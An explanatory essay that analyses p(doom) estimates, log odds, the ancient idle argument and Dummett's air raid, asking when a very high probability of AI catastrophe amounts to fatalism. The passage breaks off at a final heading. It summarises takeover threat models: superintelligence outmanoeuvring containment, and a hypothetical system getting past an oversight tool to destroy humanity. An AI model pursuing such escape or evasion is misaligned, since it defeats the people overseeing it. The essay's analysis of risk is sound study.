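# When a very high probability of AI catastrophe amounts to fatalism

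## What an estimate of 95 or 99 percent says

People who study AI's long-term dangers use "p(doom)" to mean a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The term began around 2009 as a joke on internet forums about rational thinking. AI researchers adopted it, and newspapers followed in 2023. It reached a far larger public in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, and Evan Hubinger publicly backed it. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

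The feared disaster is usually that humans either turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains. The highest estimates rest mainly on loss of control. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sets out the reasoning. Companies will build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the brightest humans in every domain, before anyone has solved alignment. Such a system would pursue goals incompatible with human interests and outmanoeuvre any human effort to contain it. Someone who thinks each of these steps is nearly certain will put p(doom) near 100 percent.

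An estimate of 95 or 99 percent is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Someone with a 95 percent credence in doom is as confident of it as they would be of drawing a red ball from an urn that holds 95 red balls and 5 white ones. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts such estimates with the work of John Graunt, who in 1662 used London's parish death records to show that roughly 36 of every 100 children died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat Graunt's sums. No comparable records exist for civilisations that built superintelligence, so a p(doom) is based on a person's judgement of the arguments. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks and has offered estimates of his own, told CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess".

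### Which disaster, by when, and on what condition

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades scoring expert predictions, found many of them too vague to score. His remedy, as Tim Harford explained in the Financial Times in September 2026, was to give each forecast an objective measure and a deadline. Most quoted values of p(doom) have neither, and the number can change a great deal depending on which measure and deadline are used.

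What an estimate means depends most on the outcome it covers. In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, an anonymous alignment researcher gave a 25 percent chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and an 85 percent chance that it permanently disempowers humanity by then. A reporter could truthfully print either figure as this person's p(doom). Amadori and colleagues use the label "extinction doctrine" for a family of views that also covers the collapse of civilisation and the permanent subjugation of a surviving humanity, because they consider these outcomes about as large and irreversible as extinction. Someone using a stricter definition might expect AI to kill all but a few thousand people and still report an extinction risk near zero.

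What an estimate means also depends on its deadline. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, puts the odds of doom "above 95 percent", according to the magazine Arc. In Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’*, he puts the chance that humanity won't have another decade at more than 50 percent. These estimates are compatible, because a person can put half of the probability in the next ten years and most of the rest later. Original deadlines also get lost when estimates are retold. Hubinger's estimate was more than 10 percent "within the next decade", while The Irish Times reported a forecast from an Anthropic researcher of more than 10 percent by 2030. If the risk were spread evenly over time, the first would come to about 1 percent a year and the second to more than 2.5 percent.

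An estimate of 99 percent may also be conditional. "Superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone" is a claim about what happens if somebody builds it. Suppose a person thinks there is a 99 percent chance of doom if superintelligence arrives, a 60 percent chance that it arrives, and no chance of doom by any other route. Their overall p(doom) is 0.99 × 0.60, or about 59 percent. A reader who mistakes the 99 percent for the overall figure will think the person is much more pessimistic than they are.

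Even when all of this is specified, one person may have two estimates. In a June 2024 session with the evaluation group METR, Hinton gave an estimate of more than 50 percent based on his own independent impression, and 10 to 20 percent after taking other people's views into account.

### The range of current estimates

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, give the highest estimates. In *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, a 2025 New York Times profile, the reporter recalls Yudkowsky giving a 99.5 percent chance at their first meeting. Yudkowsky dislikes being asked for such a number. In an exchange reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he complains that people treat it as "some sort of weird astrological sign", which does not help anyone think about the underlying facts.

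Axios puts Yampolskiy's estimate at 99.99 percent, and TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* put it at 99.999999 percent in 2024. Yampolskiy himself relied less on numbers in two long interviews. In the first, from June 2024, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* attributes the phrase "99.99 and many more nines" to the host. When asked directly for the probability, Yampolskiy first asked about the timeframe. Told to assume a hundred years, he compared lasting control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine and called it impossible. In the second, from April 2026 and transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he said that if AI systems pass from human level to superhuman level, "we are done". Both statements apply only if somebody builds superintelligence, and in the 2026 interview Yampolskiy also thought that the United States and China could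 agree not to.

Most other well-known estimates are far lower. Axios reports 10 to 20 percent for Hinton, who told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable. He added that nobody knows how to estimate the chance, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). His 10 percent figure is close to Hubinger's, which has the same ten-year deadline.

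AI researchers disagree widely about the probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment. In a survey from December 2024 that Richard Hanania reproduces, a quarter of the researchers gave 1 percent or less, the median was 10 percent, and the top quarter gave 25 percent or more, with some answers as high as 100 percent.

Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, give even lower estimates. The Irish Times cites a study in which they put AI-caused extinction by the end of the century at 0.38 percent, and an AI catastrophe killing at least a tenth of the population at 2.1 percent. Their estimates are lower than the researchers' partly because the researchers' question included disempowerment. But the gap between the forecasters' 0.38 percent and Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent is too large for definitions to explain, and reflects a disagreement about what is likely to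 happen.

### Odds and log odds

Percentages are a poor scale for comparing beliefs near certainty, because they squeeze large differences into the last few points. Odds avoid this. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 95 percent probability of doom means odds of 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. Log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base 2 they are measured in bits, and each added bit doubles the odds.

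| Probability of doom | Chance of survival | Odds of doom | Log odds of doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 to 1 | 0 bits |
| 95% | 1 in 20 | 19 to 1 | 4.2 bits |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 99 to 1 | 6.6 bits |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 999 to 1 | 10.0 bits |

Raising the probability of doom from 95 to 99 percent adds only four percentage points, but it cuts the chance of survival to a fifth of what it was, from 5 percent to 1 percent. In log odds the step is 2.4 bits, more than half the distance from an even chance to 95 percent. The next step in the table, from 99 to 99.9 percent, adds less than one percentage point and removes nine tenths of the remaining chance of survival.

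Bits also measure how much evidence a belief needs. Suppose someone starts at even odds and learns a fact that is twice as likely in a world heading for doom as in a world that survives. That fact is one bit of evidence, and it doubles the odds of doom to 2 to 1, or 67 percent. Four independent facts of that strength bring the odds to 16 to 1, or 94 percent. Reaching 99 percent takes between six and seven, and reaching 99.9 percent takes about ten. No finite number reaches 100 percent, where the odds of doom are infinite. An estimate of 99.9 percent can still move in either direction with further evidence.

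Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent is 7.6 bits above even odds, and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is about 8 bits below. The two beliefs are therefore about equally extreme, and someone starting from even odds would need roughly as much evidence to reach one as the other. The two figures quoted for Yampolskiy, 99.99 and 99.999999 percent, leave humanity one chance in ten thousand and one in a hundred million, though most readers would take them for the same opinion. Cosmos Institute lists Yudkowsky at "roughly 95–100 percent", a range that runs from a one-in-twenty chance of survival to none.

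### The claim that doom is locked in

Some people hold, or sound as if they hold, the different belief that the catastrophe is already locked in, meaning that no action still available to anyone would change the outcome, as with an asteroid too large and too close to deflect. Applied to AI, the claim is that no treaty, research result, government or company can now change whether humanity survives. A p(doom) of 99 percent is only an estimate of how likely the catastrophe is, and it leaves open whether the remaining 1 percent depends on anything people do.

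Clear statements of the lock-in claim are hard to find among prominent pessimists. The nearest is a 2022 post by Yudkowsky, which Lawfare quotes as saying that survival "is unattainable". Taken literally, that is a claim of lock-in, but in the same post Yudkowsky urged readers to measure their efforts by how much they could raise the log odds of survival. He has since insisted that the post "was about fighting for changes in log-odds" and that he never tried to give an absolute number in it. Log odds can only change if the outcome is still open, so the literal reading of "unattainable" does not fit the rest of the post.

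In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, the point of no return lies in the future. Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* summarises the book as saying that companies on their present path will eventually build a model that breaks free, after which humanity's fate is sealed. Until then, it is still possible to stop. The Singju Post introduces its interview with Yampolskiy as an argument that humanity "has already lost the battle for control", but the transcript does not support that description. When a host suggests accepting, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence kills everyone within ten years, Yampolskiy answers, "Let's not accept it," and advises against building it.

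So the two beliefs differ in content, and the people best known for very high estimates mostly say they hold the one that leaves something to do. It is less obvious whether the difference affects decisions. Suppose two engineers are each offered the chance to leave a well-paid job and spend five years campaigning for an international ban on superintelligence. The first thinks doom is locked in and declines because the campaign cannot save anyone. The second puts doom at 99 percent and also declines, saying that it is 99 percent anyway. Their choices alone would not show which engineer held which belief. If they also chose alike in every other case, the 1 percent would make no practical difference. What would someone who believes doom is 99 percent likely do differently from someone who believes it is locked in?

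## What fatalism claims, and the argument for it

Fatalism is the view that an outcome will be the same whatever anyone does, so anyone who believes that AI doom is inevitable is a fatalist about it. Philosophers have argued about fatalism since antiquity, usually with examples from illness and war. The best-known argument for making no effort closely resembles the remark of the engineer who turned down the campaign because doom is "99 percent anyway".

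### Fatalism and its neighbours

In everyday speech, "fatalism" usually means resignation towards something that seems inevitable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* notes. Philosophers use the word for a claim about what people have the power to do, and some versions of the claim are much stronger than others. Craig (1998), in *Fatalism*, describes a version on which human choices have no influence on future events, and finds it barely coherent. A critic replied in the Blog of the APA's *David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (2019) that this attacks a claim nobody disputes. Choices do influence events; for example, people who put the kettle on generally get hot water.

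Fatalism about a single outcome is easier to make sense of, and it can be true. For example, nothing anyone does today will stop the next solar eclipse. The claim that AI catastrophe is unavoidable is fatalism of this limited kind.

People often mistake three other beliefs or attitudes for fatalism. The differences are easiest to see in someone with a serious illness who has to decide whether to take a drug.

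- **Fatalism.** The patient believes that the illness will kill her whether or not she takes the drug.
- **Determinism.** The patient believes that the state of the world at any one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* illustrates this with an idea of the French mathematician Laplace: an intelligence that knew every force and every position could calculate the entire future. The patient can believe this and still take the drug, because the drug may be one of the causes that lead to her recovery.
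- **Pessimism.** The patient gives herself one chance in twenty, and takes the drug because without it she would have none.
- **Resignation.** The patient believes her doctor that the drug works, but she is worn out and stops taking it.

A fatalist can be an optimist. A patient who is sure she will recover with or without the drug is a fatalist, and so is someone who is sure that superintelligence will turn out well no matter who builds it or how.

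### The idle argument and Chrysippus's reply

Aristotle remarked that if everything happened of necessity, nobody would need to deliberate or take trouble over anything. Later philosophers turned this remark into a full argument. The earliest complete version to survive is in Cicero's *De Fato*, written in 44 BC. Philosophers named it the "idle argument", Cicero explains, because anyone who obeyed it would do nothing at all. It concerns a sick person who is wondering whether to call a doctor:

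1. If it is fated that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is fated that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. Either it is fated that you will recover or it is fated that you will not.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

The Christian theologian Origen, in *Against Celsus*, gave almost the same version in the third century, with "decreed" in place of "fated". The argument was meant to show that belief in fate has an unacceptable consequence, which was a problem for the Stoics, who held that fate governs every event. But Cicero saw that the argument also works without fate if "it is fated that you will recover" is replaced with "it has been true from all eternity that you will recover". In that form it is a problem for anyone who thinks that statements about the future are already true or false,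 even if they don't believe in gods or destiny.

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, accepted that everything is fated but rejected the argument's conclusion. He distinguished simple facts from complex ones. "Socrates will die on a given day" is simple, because the day is fixed whatever Socrates does. "Laius will have a son, Oedipus" is complex, because nobody can sensibly add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman". In complex cases the outcome and the means are fated together, which Chrysippus called being "condestinate", or co-fated. If a patient recovers through treatment, her recovery is co-fated with calling the doctor. The argument's opening line is therefore false for her, because she is fated to recover but would not recover without the doctor.

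Origen made the same point with a parody. In the parody, it is decreed either that you will have children or that you won't, so having sex is pointless. Origen replied that sex is not pointless, because you can't conceive children without it. By the same reasoning, a patient whose recovery depends on medicine does not call the physician in vain.

The sceptic Carneades was not satisfied with Chrysippus's answer. He argued that if earlier causes bring about everything, then necessity governs everything and nothing is in our power. Since some things are in our power, he concluded, fate does not bring about everything. His objection to the claim that a fated call to the doctor is a free one raises a serious question about free will, but it does not support the idle argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* points out that "if I don't seek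 treatment, I will die" can be true even if earlier causes guarantee both the treatment and the recovery. A patient who knows that it is true has a reason to call the doctor.

Chrysippus's reply leaves room for fatalism about particular outcomes, since he agreed that some facts are simple, such as that everyone dies eventually, whatever they do. We cannot settle by logic alone whether AI doom is a simple fact or a complex one, because that depends on how AI systems, companies and governments behave. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes extinction a complex fact by tying it to somebody building superintelligence. The title has the same form as the oracle's warning to Laius, which Origen quotes: "if you beget a son, your son shall murder you". Origen took the warning as evidence that Laius was free to remain childless, since the oracle would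 not have told him to do something impossible.

### Dummett's air raid

A modern version of the argument circulated in London when the city was being bombed in the Second World War. In *Bringing About the Past*, the British philosopher Michael Dummett (1964) imagined hearing the siren and setting off for the shelter, only to be stopped by a fatalist. The fatalist argues that you are either going to die in this raid or you are not. If you are, any precautions you take will be ineffective, and if you are not, they will be superfluous, so there is no point in taking them. Some Londoners said of individual bombs that a bomb either had your number on it or didn't.

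One reply is to deny that "you will die in this raid" is true or false before the raid is over. Many scholars read Aristotle as answering fatalism this way. Dummett thought this reply would not help, because the fatalist could restart the argument with "either that statement is going to become true or it is going to become false".

The fatalist argues that if you are going to survive, you will survive even if you take no precautions, so precautions are superfluous. Dummett found the mistake in the word "superfluous". The argument requires "if you take no precautions, you will survive" to be true simply because you will survive. But in that loose sense of "if", "if you take no precautions, you will die" can also be true, provided that you do take precautions. Precautions can save your life when you will survive if you take them and die if you don't. Both of those statements are compatible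 with the fatalist's, so the fatalist has given no reason to think that precautions are superfluous.

Suppose a woman goes to the shelter and comes back in the morning to find her house in ruins. When the siren sounded, it was already true that she would survive the night. It was true because she was going to go to the shelter.

Bledin, in *Fatalism and the Logic of Unconditionals*, grants the fatalist more than Dummett did. In his version, someone is interrupted at supper and must choose between finishing her meal and going outside. Assuming that she is going to die, it is better to finish her meal first than to go outside and die anyway. Assuming that she is going to live, it is again better to finish her meal. So staying is better whether or not she is going to die. Bledin accepts all of this and rejects only the last step, which concludes from it that staying is better. Each half of the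 reasoning assumes an outcome that the diner doesn't know and that her choice may affect.

Bledin then assigns probabilities and values to the diner's case. A large bomb, a small bomb and no bomb are equally likely. A large bomb kills her wherever she is, and a small one kills her only if she stays at the table. Survival is worth 100 units, death is worth −100, and going to the shelter subtracts 1 unit for the effort. The last column gives the average of the three outcomes.

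| | Large bomb | Small bomb | No bomb | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the shelter | −101 | 99 | 99 | 32.3 |
| Stay at the table | −100 | −100 | 100 | −33.3 |

The shelter is the better choice by almost 66 units. It cuts her chance of dying from two in three to one in three. The fatalist overlooks this by ignoring how likely she is to die under each choice.

The same pattern of reasoning can be used to argue for smoking. Charlow (2022), in *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Decision*, considers a smoker who would rather smoke if he is going to get cancer, and would also rather smoke if he isn't. It seems to follow that he should smoke, but smoking makes cancer more likely. An argument that one option is better in every case is safe only when the choice doesn't affect which case occurs, and Charlow says such arguments fail because this independence is missing.

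### Putting "99 percent likely" in place of "fated"

The engineer who puts doom at 99 percent doesn't believe in fate, and doesn't claim to know how things will end. But the refusal to campaign can rest on an argument with much the same shape:

1. Doom is 99 percent likely.
2. So doom is 99 percent likely if I campaign for a ban on superintelligence.
3. And doom is 99 percent likely if I don't.
4. So there is no point in campaigning.

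The opening line is an overall estimate, while the two lines after it are conditional estimates. The overall estimate is an average of the conditional ones, weighted by how likely each course of action is:

p(doom) = P(doom if I campaign) × P(I campaign) + P(doom if I don't) × P(I don't)

Many different pairs of conditional estimates average 99 percent, so that figure does not imply that the probability of doom is the same whatever the engineer does. The engineer needs this as an extra premise to reach the conclusion. A fatalist needs the broader premise that the probability is the same whatever anyone does, which the figure does not imply either.

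Two imaginary towns under bombardment show why. In the first, the bombs will kill 99 of every 100 residents, and the shelters give no protection. In the second, the bombs will kill everyone who stays home and no one in a shelter, but only one resident in 100 will go to a shelter. An outsider who knew all this would put a randomly chosen resident's chance of dying at 99 percent in both towns. Yet going to a shelter makes no difference in the first town, while in the second it saves anyone who does it. A resident who knows only the outsider's figure therefore cannot tell whether going to a shelter would help her.

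Residents of the second town who stay at home because they hear "99 percent" are also reasoning in a circle, since the figure is that high only because residents stay at home. The same thing can happen with estimates of p(doom). If a forecaster arrives at 99 percent partly by predicting that governments will never agree to a ban, a government cannot use that figure as its reason for refusing.

Dummett's paper helps show when a forecast rules out action. He wrote that people know about the future in two ways, by predicting it from causal laws and by knowing what they intend to do. Someone who thinks she can predict that an event won't happen cannot consistently believe that she can bring it about. So if a person could predict from causal laws that humanity will not survive whatever she or anyone else does, she would be right to think her efforts useless. She could not conclude this from a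 forecast that depends on what people are expected to choose.

The extra premise, that the risk is the same under every policy, may still be true. Someone might argue that every ban would fail because countries would cheat, and that no amount of research will solve alignment in time, but those claims need evidence of their own. Even with that evidence, rounding can hide a difference between policies. Estimates of 98.6 and 99.4 percent both round to 99, yet humanity's chance of survival is more than twice as high at 98.6.

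The engineer's narrower premise is easier to believe than the fatalist's. Someone can think that an international ban would save humanity and also that five years of their own campaigning would not make a ban more likely. That person is not a fatalist, because they think the outcome depends on what governments do. Yet they may decline to campaign, as a fatalist would.

### Two tests for functional fatalism

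Functional fatalism means giving catastrophe a probability below 100 percent that still leads to the same choices as believing it is inevitable. A person can be a functional fatalist by either of two tests. The first is whether their beliefs support those choices, and the second is whether they actually make them.

A person passes the decision test if the best choice, given their own estimates, values and options, is the same one that would be best if the outcome were locked in. They pass the conduct test if they in fact act as though the outcome were locked in.

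Someone who treats doom as locked in can still act. The Stoics are said to have compared people to a dog tied to a moving cart, which can trot along willingly or be dragged, but goes where the cart goes either way. On the simplest reading, the dog can still choose how comfortable the journey will be. Someone who believed that AI doom was locked in might spend their savings, see more of their family or try to comfort other people, but they would have no reason to give anything up to prevent it.

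The conduct test is therefore informative only for choices where a chance of preventing doom would be a reason to act. An engineer who refuses to campaign because they are caring for a sick parent might refuse at any p(doom), so the refusal is weak evidence that they treat doom as locked in.

Bledin's air raid shows how someone can pass the conduct test but fail the decision test. Suppose a diner accepts all of his numbers, shrugs and stays at the table. She passes the conduct test because she behaves as though nothing could protect her. She fails the decision test because, by the numbers she accepts, going to the shelter is much the better choice. If she were going to die whatever she did, going there would be a waste of effort.

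A diner might be 99 percent sure that a large bomb is coming and think that otherwise there will be no bomb. By her estimates, the shelter cannot improve her chances and going there takes effort, so staying is best, just as it would be if her death were inevitable. She therefore passes the decision test, but when the siren sounds she goes to the shelter out of habit, so she fails the conduct test.

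The engineer who said "it is 99 percent anyway" passes the conduct test, at least for this one refusal. We can't tell from the remark whether they also pass the decision test, because they didn't say how likely they think doom would be if they campaigned. They may believe that five years of campaigning would achieve nothing, or too little to be worth it. If so, refusing is the best choice given their beliefs, and a friend who wanted to change their mind would have to show that the campaign could achieve more than they think. But if they believe the campaign would help enough to be worth five years, they are making the mistake in the idle argument, and the friend could accept all their estimates and still advise them to campaign.

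## The level of risk and the difference an action makes

The difference an action makes is the chance of survival if someone takes it, minus the chance if nobody does. If an international ban on superintelligence would raise humanity's chance of survival from 1 percent to 6 percent, the ban makes a difference of 5 percentage points. An engineer deciding whether to campaign for a ban needs an estimate of this kind, and can't work it out from a p(doom) of 99 percent.

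The level of risk limits how much an action can help, because no action can remove more risk than there is. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.38 percent if people carry on as they are cannot expect any policy to lower it by more than 0.38 percentage points. For someone at 99 percent the limit is 99 points, but the actual reduction could be anything from zero up to that limit. Some actions could also raise the risk.

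### God's coin and Pascal's mugging

Critics sometimes dismiss work on AI safety as a Pascal's mugging. In that thought experiment, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. You don't believe him, but he can always name a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh the wallet. The critics think AI safety advocates use the survival of humanity in the same way. Advocates often answer that their work can't be a Pascal's mugging, because the probability of AI catastrophe is high.

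In April 2026 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that both sides were wrong. In his example, God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think it extremely unlikely that he can, but he replies that the number of people affected is large enough to outweigh the low odds. When you object that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he says that hell is not improbable, since its chance is 50 percent. He is right about that, but you still have no reason to pay him. His offer is a mugging because the probability that your wallet changes where everyone goes is tiny.

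An advocate therefore has to show that the work could avert doom, which a high p(doom) does not establish. Thornley thought that an individual's chance of averting it was high enough, because the outcome is still open and most people are only about four acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. The second reason is weak, because nearly everyone is connected to somebody powerful by a short chain, and very few people have ever changed a president's mind. But Thornley needed only a chance far better than the stranger's, and that is easy to grant.

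Some readers replied that the dispute is usually about what governments should do. A critic who has heard a lot about the stakes but little about the risk may assume the risk is tiny. "p(doom) is high" is a good answer to that critic, provided both sides assume that a determined government could reduce a large risk. That assumption is fair for someone whose estimate is 20 or 50 percent, but much less safe for someone at 99 percent, who may have reached that figure by concluding that governments can't help.

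Another reply was that many small actions can add up. Suppose the alley is full of people, and the coin is sure to land heads if they all hand over their wallets. Each wallet contributes only a tiny share of that result, but if everyone refuses for that reason, they all risk hell to keep their wallets. Similarly, if 10,000 people working on AI safety would together cut p(doom) by 5 percentage points, their average contribution would be 5 in a million. A foundation deciding whether to pay all 10,000 should consider the full 5-point reduction. A single volunteer is in a harder position, because she can't decide for the other 9,999, and her contribution may depend on how many of them take part.

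The stranger in the alley also cannot do any harm, since he either fixes the coin or does nothing. People who work on AI safety disagree about which of their colleagues' projects raise the risk. If a project has a 3 in a million chance of averting doom and a 2 in a million chance of causing it, on net it lowers the risk by only 1 in a million.

### Three ways to reach 99 percent

Imagine three people, Anna, Ben and Clara, who all put doom at 99 percent.

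Anna thinks nothing anyone does will affect whether AI destroys humanity. She is 99 percent confident that it will, and gives the other 1 percent to the possibility that it won't, perhaps because nobody can build superintelligence. On her view, a treaty would not change either probability.

Ben is 90 percent confident that doom is unavoidable. If it isn't, he thinks humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving without a large safety effort by governments and a 60 percent chance with one. The overall chance of survival is therefore 1 percent without the effort (0.10 × 0.10) and 6 percent with it (0.10 × 0.60).

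Clara estimates the probability of doom at 99.9 percent if somebody builds superintelligence and 10 percent if governments sign a treaty against building it. She thinks there is only a 1 percent chance that they will sign, and that somebody will build it if they don't. Her overall estimate is therefore (0.99 × 0.999) + (0.01 × 0.10), or 99.0 percent.

| | Doom without the action | Doom with the action | Difference made |
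|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (any action) | 99% | 99% | 0 points |
| Ben (safety effort) | 99% | 94% | 5 points |
| Clara (treaty) | 99.9% | 10% | 89.9 points |

Anna is a fatalist. Ben is close to being one, because he thinks catastrophe is probably unavoidable, but he also thinks the safety effort would make survival six times as likely. Clara believes governments could remove most of the danger by signing a document.

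Clara's p(doom) of 99 percent depends mostly on her forecast that governments won't sign a treaty. About nine tenths of the remaining 1 percent chance of survival comes from the cases in which they do sign. If she came to think a treaty was as likely as not, her p(doom) would fall to about 55 percent, even if she had learned nothing new about AI.

The difference a campaign makes to p(doom) is the increase in the chance of a treaty multiplied by the difference the treaty would make. On Clara's figures, a campaign that raised the chance of a treaty from 1 to 2 percent would lower p(doom) by 0.9 points and nearly double humanity's chance of survival. One person who raised it by one in a million would lower p(doom) by 0.9 in a million. Whether that is worth five years of an engineer's life depends on how much a small change in probability is worth.

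Yudkowsky's first complaint about p(doom), in the thread that *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces, is that people should want "action-conditional doom", the probability of doom given a particular course of action. He would rather ask people for the least demanding policy they think would prevent extinction. Anna would answer that there isn't one, and Clara would name the treaty. Ben would struggle, because the best policy he knows of still leaves doom at 94 percent. A commenter on the thread raised the same problem, noting that policies change the probability of extinction and asking whether Yudkowsky meant one that lowers it to 50 percent, 10, 1 or 0. It is simpler to ask for two numbers, the chance of doom with a given policy and the chance without it.

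### "If anyone builds it" and forecasts about people

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a conditional estimate, like Clara's 99.9 percent. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes the full thesis, which adds a further condition. Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die if any group builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. A reader can accept this and still have a low p(doom), by expecting governments to forbid the project or researchers to find much better methods first. The possibility of better methods matters to anyone who asks for the risk "under present techniques". A commenter on Yudkowsky's thread objected that the answer could greatly overstate the danger, because companies will build superintelligence with whatever techniques they have by then.

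Getting from the book's thesis to an overall estimate near 100 percent requires predicting what people will do. Kraus quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point" and Yudkowsky's 2022 forecast that humanity would not solve alignment "or even try very hard". Yudkowsky's figure of 99.5 percent must have included such forecasts. Yet the book also proposes a treaty under which governments would monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down research that could lead to superintelligence.

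Predicting that people won't act can be fatalism, depending on the reason for the prediction. Clara is not a fatalist about doom, since she thinks the outcome depends on whether governments sign the treaty. But she may be a fatalist about the treaty, which she gives only a 1 percent chance. If she thinks governments will refuse no matter what voters, scientists or other governments do, she is a fatalist about the treaty, and on her view doom is almost unavoidable too. If she thinks they will refuse because too few people will press them, her forecast gives her a reason to press them.

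People who call a slowdown hopeless can likewise mean two different things. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* collects objections its author had heard, including that coordinating with the whole world is extremely hard, and that slowing AI is futile because you will probably die a few years later anyway. The first objection is about whether governments can reach an agreement, and only the second implies that an agreement would be worthless even if every government signed it.

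In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) questions the common belief that coordination is infeasible. She grants that an ordinary person faces obstacles, but observes that four of the people caught up in the race themselves say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. A bystander can reasonably forecast what those four will do, but the four have to decide it. They can also influence one another through their public predictions, because a leader who announces that rivals will never slow down gives those rivals reason to expect a race and prepare for it.

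A low estimate can also depend on a forecast of how people will act. Someone might put the probability of catastrophe at 90 percent if companies are careless and 2 percent if they are careful, and be 97 percent sure that they will be careful. Their overall estimate would be under 5 percent. A company that took this figure as permission to be careless would be misreading it, because the estimate is low only because the person expects companies to be careful.

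A real proposal resembles Clara's case, with less extreme numbers. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published Plan A, under which each country would regulate its own AI companies and all countries could verify what the others were doing. *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes it as a road map, in contrast to the group's earlier predictions. According to Rodriguez and Cox, who summarised the plan for a podcast, the group gives it or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if it does. These figures rule out a p(doom) of 99 percent. Even if doom were certain without the plan, a 5 percent chance of the plan and an 85 percent chance of survival under it would give humanity a little over a 4 percent chance of survival. To reach 99 percent, someone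 would have to be far more pessimistic than the group about whether governments will act, or about what they could achieve.

### Where the remaining chance lies

Treaties are only one way humanity might survive. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four, which they treat as successive layers of protection. They count humanity as surviving only if, for a few thousand years, it avoids extinction, near-extinction and the loss of control over its own choices.

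| Survival story | Why humanity survives | Main obstacle | What people should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful | AI is improving fast, with much talent and money behind it | Very little |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful | Developers are in a race that none of them can stop alone | Use AI accidents to win support for a ban |
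| Alignment | Powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity | AI systems and humans compete for resources and control | Research alignment, and treat AI systems as partners |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Small risks of failure add up over thousands of years | Build better tools for monitoring and shutdown |

Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail, so Cappelen and colleagues multiply the layers' chances of failure. Each chance is estimated on the assumption that the earlier layers have failed. If every layer has a 50 percent chance of working, p(doom) is 0.5 to the fourth power, or about 6 percent. For someone they call a pessimist, who gives every layer a 10 percent chance of working, p(doom) is about 66 percent.

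Under their method, someone who puts the risk at 99 percent has to be much more pessimistic. Four chances of failure can multiply to 99 percent only if each is at least 99 percent, so this person can't give any story more than a 1 percent chance once the earlier ones have failed. If the four are equally promising, each gets about a quarter of 1 percent. Anybody who thinks there is a 3 percent chance of solving alignment after both plateaus fail has to put the risk below 99 percent. The method leaves out survival by some fifth route, which would lower the estimate a little further.

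The last 1 percent, the chance of survival, can come from any of the four stories, and which one it comes from affects whether anyone can raise it. If it all comes from the technical plateau, humanity will survive only if superintelligence turns out to be too hard to build. Nobody can do much about that, and the person is in Anna's position. If it comes from a ban, the person has good reason to think about treaties, as Clara does. If it comes from alignment or oversight, research could raise it.

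Work on one story can even undermine another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety tool stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody feels the need for a ban, and humanity loses its best chance of one. Companies carry on, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same tool and destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since accidents do harm and preventing any particular one may hardly affect the chance of a ban. But someone who expects oversight to save humanity and someone who expects only a ban to do so could disagree about whether the tool raised or lowered p(doom).

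### Is doom overdetermined?

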